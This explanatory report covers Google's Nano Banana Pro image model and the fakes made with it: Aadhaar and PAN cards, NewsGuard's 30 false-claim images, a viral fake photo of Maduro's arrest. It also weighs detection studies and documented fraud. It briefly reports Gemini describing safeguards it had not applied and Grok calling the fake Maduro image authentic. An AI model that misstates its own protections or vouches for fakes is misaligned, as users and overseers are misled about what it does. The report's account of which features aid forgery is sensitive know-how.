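# Realistic fake documents and images from Google's Nano Banana Pro

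## What did Google release, and why could it make convincing documents?

Nano Banana Pro, officially named Gemini 3 Pro Image, is a Google AI model that generates images from written instructions and edits images users supply. Google released it on 20 November 2025, two days after Gemini 3 Pro, the general-purpose model it is built on. Within days, users and reporters had used it to make convincing identity cards, news screenshots and pictures of public figures. This was a problem for the many banks, employers and online shops that accept a picture of a document as evidence.

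Gemini 3 Pro accepts images as well as text, so a user can show it a picture and ask whether it looks real. Google marks Nano Banana Pro's output with SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels that matching software can detect. For most users, it also adds a small, visible Gemini sparkle logo in a corner. Google also uses C2PA metadata, a signed record of an image's origin stored in the file rather than in the pixels.

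### Release, access and price

Google has given the name "Nano Banana" to several models. The first, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, came out in August 2025 and went viral as people used it to turn themselves into miniature figurines and restore old photos, according to Android Authority's *Nano Banana Pro is here* (2025). Before Pro launched in November, some testers and journalists called it "Nano Banana 2", and BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* still uses that name. Google then gave the name to a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on 26 February 2026. This model is faster and cheaper than Pro, and Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, said it would bring features once exclusive to Pro to more people. It also replaced Pro as the standard image model in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Google's release log for developers lists Pro's move from preview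 to general availability on 28 May 2026 and an update called Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October.

At launch, almost anyone could try the Pro model. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, it was available worldwide in the Gemini app. Subscribers got a larger quota than free users, who were switched to the original Nano Banana when theirs ran out. Google also added the model to its advertising, slide-making and note-taking products, and Adobe and Figma built it into their design software.

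The launch post gave no figure for the free quota, and press accounts conflict. PhoneArena reported in late November 2025 that Google had cut it from three images a day to two because of heavy demand, but 9to5Google still listed three in January 2026. By April 2026, Google's table of limits showed no Nano Banana Pro images for users without a plan, and up to 50 a day on AI Plus, 100 on AI Pro and 1,000 on AI Ultra. The February announcement had mentioned continued access only for Pro and Ultra. Users without a plan could still make up to 20 images a day with Nano Banana 2. Google charges $19.99 a month for AI Pro in the United States; Ultra cost $249.99 in April 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026).

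Developers reach the model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to Google's. Google charged for this from the start. Its price lists of March and October 2026 both show $0.134 for an image at 1K or 2K resolution (roughly 1,000 or 2,000 pixels along each side of a square) and $0.24 at 4K. A thousand 2K images cost $134, or $67 through Google's batch service. The first Nano Banana costs $0.039 an image. Nano Banana 2.1 costs about $0.05 at 2K, so the price of comparable features has already fallen.

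### The features that matter for fakes

For years, AI-made pictures were often easy to recognize. Text came out as letter-like shapes that spelled nothing, and faces had smooth, glossy skin, lit as if for an advertisement. Bad lettering alone was enough to expose a forged receipt or identity card, since these documents consist mostly of text.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in how the models work. Outlook Business' *Beware! ChatGPT's Image Generator Can Create 'Fake' Aadhaar, PAN Cards* contrasts two OpenAI models. The earlier one, DALL-E 3, reconstructed a picture from a text prompt by removing noise from its pixels, while GPT-4o produces images in the same model that writes text and code. Google took a similar approach with Nano Banana Pro. A model that can write a sentence is more likely to draw one correctly, and Google credits Gemini 3's grasp of language for the legible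 text.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports how human raters judged the model against its rivals. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. Under the usual formula, a 200-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 76% of comparisons, and a 50-point gap means it wins about 57%. OpenAI offers developers the GPT-4o image technology under the name GPT-Image 1.

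| Task | Nano Banana Pro | First Nano Banana | GPT-Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1198 | 997 | 1150 |
| Text editing | 1202 | 1001 | 996 |
| Editing one character | 1176 | 1075 | 1016 |
| Editing several characters | 1213 | 950 | 997 |
| General text-to-image | 1094 | 1037 | 1025 |

The new model beat the old one by about 200 points on text, but by only 57 on general image-making. OpenAI's tool was close to the new model at writing fresh text into an image, but far behind at changing text in an existing one. Google ran these comparisons itself, and they measure quality, not how often people mistake an image for a genuine photograph.

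Text editing is probably the feature most directly relevant to faking documents. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani advertise changing the language on menus, signs or documents while keeping the original style or layout. The same feature can replace a name or an amount on a real document while keeping its typefaces, spacing and background. Support for many languages puts more kinds of documents at risk. For example, India's Aadhaar (national identity) and PAN (tax number) cards are widely used as proof of identity and carry text in more than one script.

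Google DeepMind lists small text ("often blurry" at 1K resolution), long paragraphs and full pages of text among the model's known limitations. The model is therefore much better suited to producing a card, a till receipt or a screenshot of a headline than a contract or a bank statement of several pages.

Higher resolution eases part of that problem. The first Nano Banana produced images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, or about one million pixels. A square 4K image has sixteen times as many, about the same as an ordinary phone photo. The extra pixels allow finer detail in small print, and the image stays clear when a suspicious reviewer zooms in.

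The model can also combine up to 14 images supplied by the user and keep the likeness of up to five people in the result. A fake picture of a public figure is believable mainly because of the likeness, and the portrait on a fake identity card has to resemble whoever presents it. Users can also adjust the lighting, focus and camera angle to move away from the studio look that people had learned to associate with AI. According to the model card, the likeness is "not always perfect", and a viewer who knows the person well may notice the flaws.

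The model's own knowledge stops at January 2025, but it can use Google Search to find current information. Google's examples at launch were weather, sports and recipes. Correct dates, places and names make a fake news screenshot or receipt more believable. Google still lists factual accuracy as one of the model's limitations, so details that look researched may be wrong.

The model also has guardrails, the rules and filters that make it refuse certain requests. The model card lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Forged documents and impersonation are not on the list, but it is not exhaustive, and Google has a separate policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI.

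### How a photograph came to count as proof

Organisations that deal with people at a distance need something in place of the physical object, such as a photograph. Employees who used to hand paper receipts to the accounts department now photograph them in an app. Customers send shops pictures of items that arrive broken, because posting a cheap item back can cost more than it is worth. Banks, phone companies and others must carry out KYC ("know your customer") checks to establish who a new customer is, and many let applicants photograph an identity card and take a selfie instead of visiting a branch.

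Although nothing in a picture guaranteed that it was true, pictures worked fairly well as evidence, partly because altering a photograph convincingly took skill and time. Few people would spend an evening in Photoshop to get a $40 refund.

The checks mostly concern what the picture shows. An accounts clerk, or software that reads text from images, finds the merchant, date and total on a receipt and compares them with the claim. A refund desk looks for the right product and visible damage. A KYC system typically reads the name and number, tests whether the number has a valid format and compares the portrait with the selfie. None of these checks establishes that the paper or card ever existed. A photo of a card also loses much of the protection the issuer built in, such as raised print or a hologram that shifts as the card tilts.

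A check is much stronger when it uses more than the image. An employer can match a receipt to a payment on a company card, and a bank can confirm a number with the issuer or read the chip in a passport. The QR code on an Aadhaar card contains data that the issuing authority has digitally signed, so software can detect an invented code, but a clerk who only sees that a code is present learns very little. The danger from a realistic fake therefore depends heavily on how the recipient checks documents, and it is greatest where someone approves a claim because the image looks right.

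### The GPT-4o precedent

Much of this was already publicly known by the spring of 2025. OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator in ChatGPT on 25 March. Four days later, an X user, @deedydas, posted a fake receipt for $277.02 from Epic Steakhouse, a real restaurant in San Francisco, and argued that there were "too many real world verification flows that rely on 'real images' as proof". The post had more than 2.3 million views by the time The Daily Dot published *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025).

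Readers found flaws in the receipt. One knew the restaurant and pointed out that nothing there cost less than $10. Another noticed that the letters did not bend with the creased paper, and posted a more worn-looking version. Commenters immediately brought up expense claims, tax deductions and apps that pay rewards for uploaded receipts. On 2 April a different user posted another fake receipt and claimed that every detection tool had failed, but the accompanying screenshot showed only one tool, which had judged the image unlikely to be AI-made. Commenters still found a typing error and sums that did not add up.

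Indian users also posted Aadhaar and PAN cards made with the same generator. Outlook Business reported that some showed the faces of Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with QR codes and plausible numbers. These were demonstrations and jokes, and a number can look plausible without being registered, but they showed that the tool would reproduce the general look of an official card. OpenAI responded to concern about fake receipts by citing its ban on fraud and the metadata that identifies its images as made by ChatGPT. A spokesperson added that the company wanted to give users as much creative freedom as possible, and suggested that fake receipts could help teach financial literacy.

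People had been making fake receipts and identity cards with AI, and others had been raising the alarm, for eight months when Nano Banana Pro appeared. Image models could also already produce legible text, and in Google's own ratings, OpenAI's tool was only 48 points behind at this. The larger change in November was in editing. Google's model was far better than its rivals in the comparison at changing the words in an existing image without altering the rest. It also offered higher resolution, better likenesses and access to current facts through Google Search, which gives it some chance of avoiding mistakes such as implausibly low prices on a steakhouse menu. On the same day, Google launched a tool that lets anyone upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it.

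## Which fakes circulated, and how did Google respond?

In the model's first two weeks, reporters, auditors and an engineer made most of the well-known fakes to demonstrate what it would produce, and they said so when they published them. The clearest case of people mistaking a fake for a real photograph came in January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Google responded to the early criticism mainly by citing its usage policy and watermarks.

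### The first week

On 21 November, the day after the release, The Verge published *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (Ricker, 2025), a test of the free version in the Gemini app. Ricker reported no resistance to requests for a gunman in the bushes at Dealey Plaza, the site of President Kennedy's assassination, or for an airliner flying into the Twin Towers. The model produced both scenes in cartoon and photorealistic versions. The requests named neither event, but the model added the dates along the bottom, film grain, and period clothes and cars. It first drew the man at Dealey Plaza with a camera, and a single edit gave him a rifle.

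Ricker also obtained a picture of the White House on fire with emergency crews present. This could be more harmful than the historical scenes, because a reader has to check whether the building is burning now. Other images, such as Donald Duck on the London Underground during the July 2005 bombings, would fool nobody and mainly raised questions of taste and copyright. The Verge presented all of the images as AI-made, and nobody is known to have believed they were real.

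Recreations of famous photographs were less consistent. In a test for PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos*, the model's version of Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* could almost pass for another frame from the same session, but its version of *Lunch Atop a Skyscraper* distorted some of the workers' faces.

The alleged refund fraud dates from 24 November, and its only source is an X post by a user called Kapilansh. According to the post, a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, received a tray of eggs with one cracked and used Google's AI to make more than 20 look broken in a picture. Kapilansh wrote that the customer sent the picture to customer support, which immediately refunded ₹245 (less than three US dollars). Storyboard18, an Indian news site, reported the story but noted that nobody had independently verified it.

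There are other reasons for caution. Kapilansh attributed the trick to an unnamed "someone", and Storyboard18's account includes neither an order record nor a comment from Swiggy. The post also called the tool "Gemini Nano", which is the name of a small Google model that runs on phones. Storyboard18 was probably right to take this to mean Nano Banana, but the original version, not just Pro, might have been capable of the edit. The story is still plausible, since few shops would investigate a claim this small. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) gives cheque deposits and claims for damaged cars as examples of larger payments that also depend on photographs.

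The best-known AI-made fake receipts predate Nano Banana Pro. The Epic Steakhouse receipt came from GPT-4o. On 26 October, almost four weeks before Nano Banana Pro came out, the Financial Times reported a wave of AI-made expense receipts, according to PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses*. Faking receipts would be an obvious use of the new model, but no widely reported case of receipt fraud is known to involve it.

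### The Aadhaar and PAN cards

Harveen Singh Chadha, who works at the Indian company Sarvam AI, used Nano Banana Pro to make an Aadhaar card and a PAN card for an invented man called "Twitterpreet Singh", and posted both on X as a warning. NDTV's *Bengaluru Techie Flags AI Misuse After Creating Fake Aadhaar, PAN Cards* (2025) quotes him as saying that older image-checking systems are "doomed to fail". The cards looked genuine at first glance, although Deccan Herald pointed out the Gemini logo in the bottom right corner.

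Other users objected that the cards would not match official records, and that glancing at a card is not verification. Another said the Gemini app could detect the SynthID watermark. Chadha replied that nobody would run every identity document through Gemini, and asked whether hotels and airports really scan Aadhaar cards.

Both sides had a point, because they were describing different checks. A bank that looks up the number with the issuer would find no record of Twitterpreet Singh. A hotel receptionist who only looks at the card might accept it, particularly if the guest has printed it on plastic, as Deccan Herald warned. But neither NDTV nor Deccan Herald describes Chadha trying the cards on a hotel, a bank or any verification software. The cards show that the model could reproduce the look of the documents, but his claim about checking systems remains a prediction.

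Nobody is known to have used these two cards to deceive anyone. An AI-written entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India*, classifies the case as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not been reported to cause any.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a database of false claims, ran a more systematic test. It published the results on 3 December in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025). NewsGuard's analysts selected 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five in each of six categories: health, US politics, European politics, conflict in the Middle East, Russian influence operations and major brands. They reworded each claim as a short, standardised request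 and gave it to Nano Banana Pro in Gemini. The model produced an image for all 30 at the first attempt, typically within seconds.

Several images imitated news coverage. One showed a CNN report that a study had proved vaccines cause autism. Another showed a Ukrainian news site reporting that President Volodymyr Zelensky had a Russian passport and a flat in Moscow. Others resembled press photographs, including one of unauthorised people going through a ballot drop box in Arizona and one of a Delta flight attendant removing a passenger for wearing a MAGA hat. The model fulfilled all nine requests that involved public figures, who included Zelensky, Donald Trump and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

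In three cases the model also added credible details that the analysts had not asked for. When asked for a broadcast on the American channel MSNBC, now MS NOW, it produced a screenshot showing Nicolle Wallace, a real presenter on the channel. For an invented social media post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it supplied her name, Julie Masino, and used it to make an account name. The account was not hers, and the company told NewsGuard that she never made the statement.

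Chomnalez and Rubinson suggest the model ran extra searches to find such details. It can use Google Search, so this is possible, but Masino had led the company since 2023, and her name could equally have come from the training data. Either way, someone making a fake now needs to know less about the subject.

The audit is good evidence that Google's filters seldom stopped this kind of request. If the model refused one such request in ten, it would accept 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. A lower refusal rate is harder to rule out, since a model that refused one in twenty would accept 30 in a row about 21% of the time. The evidence on public figures is weaker, because a model that refused a quarter of such requests would accept nine in a row about 7.5% of the time.

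Even these figures are valid only for a random sample, and NewsGuard deliberately chose claims that an image could plausibly support, so its result does not measure the share of all false claims that the model would illustrate. NewsGuard also did not give the same 30 requests to rival models. It instead contrasted Google's tool with the policies of two rivals. OpenAI says its video generator Sora is designed to block living public figures who have not consented, and Midjourney had blocked pictures of Trump and Joe Biden before the 2024 election. These policies do not show how often either system would have refused the rest of the requests.

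In the audit, NewsGuard's own staff judged the images convincing. The company did not test whether ordinary viewers believed them or whether the images made false claims spread further. All 30 claims had circulated before NewsGuard gave them to the model.

### A fake arrest photograph that people believed

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Maduro and his wife in a raid on Caracas. At first the public had no picture of him in custody. Within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, an X user in Spain who goes by Ian Weber posted one he had made with Nano Banana Pro. It showed Maduro flanked by US forces and lacked the visible mark. Weber told the news agency AFP that he wanted to see whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral. The Star ran the interview as *'Never expected this'* (2026).

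Many users called the picture the first photo of Maduro in custody. In *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) found it in Spanish, Italian, French and Polish posts. The official account of the Portuguese far-right party Chega shared it, as did the party's founder, André Ventura. Mariusz Kamiński, a Polish member of the European Parliament, used it to taunt his country's prime minister. Several online media outlets presented it as real. One Spanish post had 2.6 million views, but view counts include people who scrolled past or suspected a fake, so the outlets that ran the picture as news are better evidence that it deceived people.

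Some users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the picture was authentic, and some got the answer that it was. AFP and other agencies quickly exposed the fake after Google's checking tool found SynthID in it. Trump had also posted his own photo, which showed Maduro blindfolded and in different clothes. Weber's picture continued to spread. Two days after posting it, he added a reply saying he had made it with AI, but the reply attracted almost no attention.

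Weber had little skill to contribute and no audience. The picture succeeded largely because, when it appeared, millions of people wanted to see an event that had really happened and had no genuine photo to compare it with. A fake of an event that never took place would have met more doubt, which limits how far the case generalises.

Later fakes are harder to attribute to Nano Banana Pro. In March 2026, several Taiwanese outlets published a picture of Maduro in a solitary cell that fact-checkers had exposed as fake in January, according to Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026). Iranian media carried fake satellite images of a damaged US base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth pictures and Google AI. Real satellite images later showed different damage to the base, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite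 images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Neither report identifies Nano Banana Pro as the tool.

### What Google's rules allowed

Google said little about individual fakes. It did not immediately reply to The Verge, and when NewsGuard sent its findings, Google's press office asked for the images and then did not comment. Benson (2025), in *People terrified after seeing what AI is now capable of*, reported on 28 November that Google had responded to the wider concerns by citing its ban on fraud and deceptive impersonation, and the two watermarks on every image. Jeremy Carrasco, who teaches people to recognise AI-made pictures, had told NBC News that Google should "pull that back", referring to how easily anyone could use the likeness of a celebrity or politician.

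The reports on the two early tests differ on whether Google had banned such pictures. Ricker wrote that Gemini prohibits content involving real figures like the president, but conceded that there is no official list of banned content. Chomnalez and Rubinson of NewsGuard found no publicly stated policy against such pictures, and Google's written rules support their finding.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out what the model should produce. The version online in August 2026 addresses child safety, dangerous activities, gore, harmful factual errors, harassment and sexual material, but does not ban depicting public figures. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* covers what users may do and has not changed since December 2024, so it was in force during both tests. It forbids impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so a labelled or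 obviously satirical picture of a president is allowed.

Ricker was probably thinking of an older restriction. After a scandal over historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google said it had tuned Gemini's image tool to avoid, among other things, depicting real people. That August, a Google product director wrote that Gemini did not support "photorealistic, identifiable individuals" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By the time Nano Banana Pro came out, that restriction no longer applied in practice.

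NewsGuard went too far in writing that the model had no stated guardrails. Google's guidelines prohibit medical information that contradicts the scientific consensus, and the model card listed a similar rule at launch. The fake CNN report on vaccines and autism appears to break that rule, as does another of NewsGuard's images, a graph showing that measles protects against cancer. The guidelines also prohibit inaccurate news about ongoing violence where it endangers people, which might cover some uses of the image of a burning White House. These images are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the pictures of Trump or Zelensky, because whether those pictures break Google's rules depends on the user's intentions.

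Intentions are also the hardest thing for a filter to judge, because a satirist and a propagandist can ask for exactly the same picture. The deception happens later, when one of them posts it without a label. To stop such fakes when they are created, Google would have to refuse some legitimate requests as well. In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google instead describes its limits as narrow and says it aims to reduce refusals over time. A New York Times test in January 2026 suggests that little had changed. Most of the generators tested, including Gemini, quickly produced convincing pictures of Maduro's arrest, according to Particle.news' *AI-Generated Images Swarm Maduro Coverage After Capture, Prompting Wave of Debunks*.

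Google mostly relies on acting against users after they misuse its tools. Chomnalez and Rubinson wrote that Google states no penalties for misleading activities, but a help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes some. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders. This gives Google some leverage over regular fraudsters who value their accounts. It would have done little about Weber, whose picture was spreading within minutes.

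Google is stricter with advertisers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*, reported in November 2026 that Google bars ads that use AI to impersonate public figures, even when the advertiser discloses this. Google also withdrew Nano Banana 2 from Google Earth within a day of adding it in the summer of 2026.

### Did Google block identity documents?

Soon after Chadha's post, Deccan Herald asked Gemini for a PAN card in the name of Bruce Wayne, Batman's alter ego. Gemini refused, saying it could not create official documents even for fictional characters. The newspaper concluded that Google had stopped the Gemini website and app from creating government-issued cards, "probably" in response to the concern.

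That may be correct, since an earlier Google editing tool would not alter identity cards, according to Gizmodo's *Google Photos Won’t Let You Use Magic Editor*. But Deccan Herald quoted no statement from Google, and no public confirmation has surfaced. Google's guidelines for Gemini do not mention identity documents, although its usage policy bans fraud, which would cover many uses of fake ones.

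A single refusal is also weak evidence that Gemini blocks all similar requests. Google warns that Gemini's answers vary, and a small change in wording can get a refused request accepted. A chatbot's explanation of its own rules is not a reliable guide either. When NewsGuard asked Gemini about its guardrails, Gemini described protections against demonstrably false information on topics of public interest, although it had already produced 30 images containing such information.

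One of those images showed a supposed Russian passport for President Zelensky. NewsGuard did not give the date of each test, so it may have made the image before Google made any change. If it made the image afterwards, the block either did not cover passports or missed one shown inside a news story. Deccan Herald tested only Gemini's website, so its test does not show whether developers using the API got the same refusal.

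## How convincing are the fakes, and how much fraud has followed?

Untrained people struggle to tell Nano Banana Pro's pictures of everyday evidence from real photographs. Identity cards are harder to fake, because someone who knows how they are printed can still find flaws in a sharp image. No one has publicly confirmed a case in which a fake made with this model cost someone money, although many such cases would be hard to recognise.

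### What untrained people can see

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study from the Université de Montréal, tested pictures of the kind people submit in small disputes. The researchers collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food, broken electronics and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators, including Nano Banana Pro, each made one picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. The researchers did not pick out the best ones, as a fraudster might.

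The researchers then recruited 136 adults online without requiring forensic training. Each person saw ten real and ten synthetic images and marked each one as real, synthetic or unsure. Four models that take images as well as text (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images.

People were right 64.8% of the time, excluding "unsure" answers. Two generators whose output was easy to recognise raised that average a lot. The table shows the share of each generator's fakes that people and the AI models identified.

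| Image generator | People | Four AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| First Nano Banana | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% detection rate for Nano Banana Pro's images as indistinguishable from chance. This is slightly too pessimistic, because people called fewer of the real photographs synthetic (35.8%). In an even mix of the two, they would be right about 56% of the time, which is still far too low to decide a claim on. Accuracy was also lower for slower answers, at about 61% among the slowest fifth compared with 72% among the fastest.

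The AI models made a different kind of mistake, classifying nearly all of Nano Banana Pro's fakes as real but never labelling a real photograph synthetic in 800 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Nano Banana Pro is built, detected only 7% of the fakes. This was partly because the models had a very high threshold for labelling an image synthetic. When the researchers ranked images by how synthetic they seemed, using the models' answers and confidence ratings instead of their final verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash placed a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A model with a better-chosen threshold could catch more fakes but would also label some real photographs synthetic.

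Asking several models does not solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same images. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. People's errors overlapped less with the models'. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it with high confidence.

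The test conditions could have made participants either better or worse at spotting fakes than refund clerks would be. Participants knew that some images might be synthetic, which few clerks are told about a particular claim. But they saw images no more than 450 pixels high, could not zoom in, and had no order history or other facts about the case. The AI models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

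### What suspicion costs honest claimants

Participants mistook real receipts and lists for fakes more often than any other type of item, calling 51.3% of them synthetic. They missed 29.1% of the fake ones. Their explanations show that they looked closely but took creases that did not join up, warped paper and poorly aligned text as signs of a fake, though all three are common on real till receipts.

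Such errors matter more when most claims are honest. If a company received 1,000 receipts, 20 of them fake, a reviewer with the study's error rates would flag about 14 of the fakes and 503 of the genuine receipts, so about 97% of the flagged receipts would be genuine. A clerk who hadn't just been warned about AI would probably flag fewer of both, but most of the flagged receipts would still be genuine.

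For an honest customer, a false alarm can mean a delayed payment, a request for more proof or an accusation of fraud. More proof may not exist if the customer paid cash or has already thrown away the spoiled food. If the claim is small, the customer may sensibly give up, and the shop then keeps money it owes. Telling staff to be more suspicious would therefore harm honest customers unless staff also learned what real receipts look like.

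The false-alarm rate may also depend on the question. In another experiment, *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 people to rate how realistic receipts looked, without asking whether they were fake. If a score of three or less out of five counts as suspecting AI, as it did in the study, people flagged only 12% of the genuine receipts and 77% of those made with OpenAI's tools. The receipts and participants also differed between the two experiments, so the wording alone may not explain the gap in false alarms.

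### What an expert sees on an identity card

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion after examining the output of a range of image models from the standpoint of manual document forensics. The tests covered making cards from scratch, placing a card template in a realistic scene, replacing a portrait and adding text. Nano Banana Pro was included in the scene and portrait tests.

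The results often looked plausible at first glance but lacked details that come from how real cards are made. A printed portrait has a grain of ink dots and a laser-engraved one has a different texture, but the models produced smooth surfaces or a regular artificial grain. They also flattened the fine background patterns found on many cards and distorted tiny lettering. In the portrait test, the models introduced flaws even in parts of the card they were not instructed to change.

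This is a qualitative study by one expert. Vinogradov gave no error rates, did not have other examiners judge the images blind, and did not submit them to a working identity-check system. The paper mostly describes the models together, including much older systems such as Stable Diffusion 2. Some of the failures, such as cartoonish styling and unreadable text, are therefore weak evidence about Nano Banana Pro, whose main advance was in rendering text. The lack of print texture is better evidence, because Vinogradov found that even the more realistic images lacked it.

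The two studies are compatible. The Montréal participants were lay people looking at objects such as cracked screens, which have no official pattern to compare against. An ordinary crack is enough to support a refund claim. Vinogradov knew what each printing method should look like and was examining objects that governments design to be hard to copy. A convincing identity card needs the right laminate, ink and microscopic lettering.

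Poor image quality can remove the expert's advantage. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression, poor light and low resolution hide the details that expose a fake. Someone who knows about security printing can do little with a small, blurred photo, because even a genuine card's microprint would not be visible in it. The reassuring result therefore applies to organisations that insist on sharp images and have a person or software examine the printing. It is less relevant to a hotel receptionist who glances at a card like Chadha's.

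Non-Latin scripts, which appear on Indian identity cards, may give reviewers another clue. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, found that image models often make typographic errors when they edit such scripts. Better training could remove this weakness.

### Software and experienced reviewers

Software can check the statements in a document against one another, which it cannot do with a photograph of broken eggs. Zhang and colleagues' receipt experiment compared 935 AI-made receipts with 300 genuine ones. They had five multimodal models check the arithmetic and shop details as well as the appearance. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real receipts. Most of the fakes had totals that did not match the listed prices, an error people miss when they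 judge by appearance.

Results varied widely by model. Grok 4 caught almost every fake but also flagged 90% of the genuine receipts, while Llama 4 Scout caught only 11% of the fakes. All the fakes came from OpenAI's tools, so even the best result may not apply to Nano Banana Pro. Zhang and colleagues expect bad arithmetic to become a less reliable sign of a fake as image models improve. Their corresponding author works for Scam.ai, which develops products for detecting document fraud.

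Detectors that look for traces of AI in the pixels have more trouble with documents than with ordinary photographs. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on documents from 13 image generators and editors. The best was right 70.2% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3%.

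The tests did not include Nano Banana Pro, but they did include Nano Banana 2. The document-trained detector scored only about 60% on that model's photographed documents and 50% on its edited electronic ones. The 85.3% average is therefore too optimistic a guide to detecting fakes from Google's models.

Researchers disagree about why detectors struggle with text. *TextFake* (2026) reports that most detectors lose accuracy as the amount of text rises. One fell from 88.6% on images with little text to 45.2% on those with a moderate amount. Fu and colleagues found a similar drop but attribute much of it to the cut-off score above which a detector calls an image fake. When they reset the cut-off for each level of text density so that every detector accepted 95% of real documents, most detectors caught more fakes in areas dense with text than in blank areas. A company that buys a detector tuned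 on holiday photos should therefore test and adjust it on its own invoices before relying on it.

People do no better at spotting fakes from some newer tools. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, in which participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

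Experience in handling documents may not help much either. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting and gave each a set of forged bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The reviewers did not know the files were forged. They cited a real sign of forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%), and in every case it was a number that failed to match, such as two different account numbers in one statement. None of their complaints about appearance pointed to an actual edit.

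AI agents made the forgeries in that study by editing PDF files, so it does not measure how well Nano Banana Pro's images would fool reviewers. It also had only three reviewers and included no genuine files, so its results cannot be used to estimate the profession's accuracy. Ren and colleagues work for, or collaborated with, Scam.ai. The study does show why experience with loans should not be confused with Vinogradov's kind of expertise. The reviewers did better when they compared numbers than when they looked for visual flaws, and Ren and colleagues had knowingly left mismatched numbers in the files.

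### What fraud is documented?

A model's ability to make a convincing receipt does not show how many people submit fake ones. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to 1 October 2026 and concluded that it cannot show how common misuse of current image models is. They note that published warnings about invoice fraud do not attribute documented cases to a named image model.

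The demonstrations of Nano Banana Pro's fakes are well documented, since Chadha published his cards and NewsGuard published its images. No financial loss from such fakes has been confirmed. The best-known fraud allegation, the egg refund, rests on one unverified post. The Maduro picture was misinformation that deceived people, but nobody is known to have lost money to it.

The most widely quoted number on expense fraud comes from AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses. It said that AI-made fakes accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. Nano Banana Pro did not come out until November, so it cannot have contributed. The percentage is also a share of the fraud detected among one vendor's customers, not of all receipts. Part of the increase could reflect better detection, since a company not yet looking for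 AI-made receipts would have found none.

OnlyFake is much stronger evidence that fake identity documents sell. According to Das and colleagues, the site charged about $15 for a fake passport or driving licence, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. But OnlyFake was already in the news in February 2024, 21 months before Google released Nano Banana Pro, and neither Das and colleagues nor Vinogradov links the site to the model.

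Das and colleagues call the site's documents AI-generated, whereas Vinogradov thinks the site probably filled in ready-made templates and used AI only for parts such as portraits and signatures. If Vinogradov is right, criminals did not need a model that could draw a whole card. That would also make it harder to estimate how much Nano Banana Pro adds to a trade that already had cheap tools.

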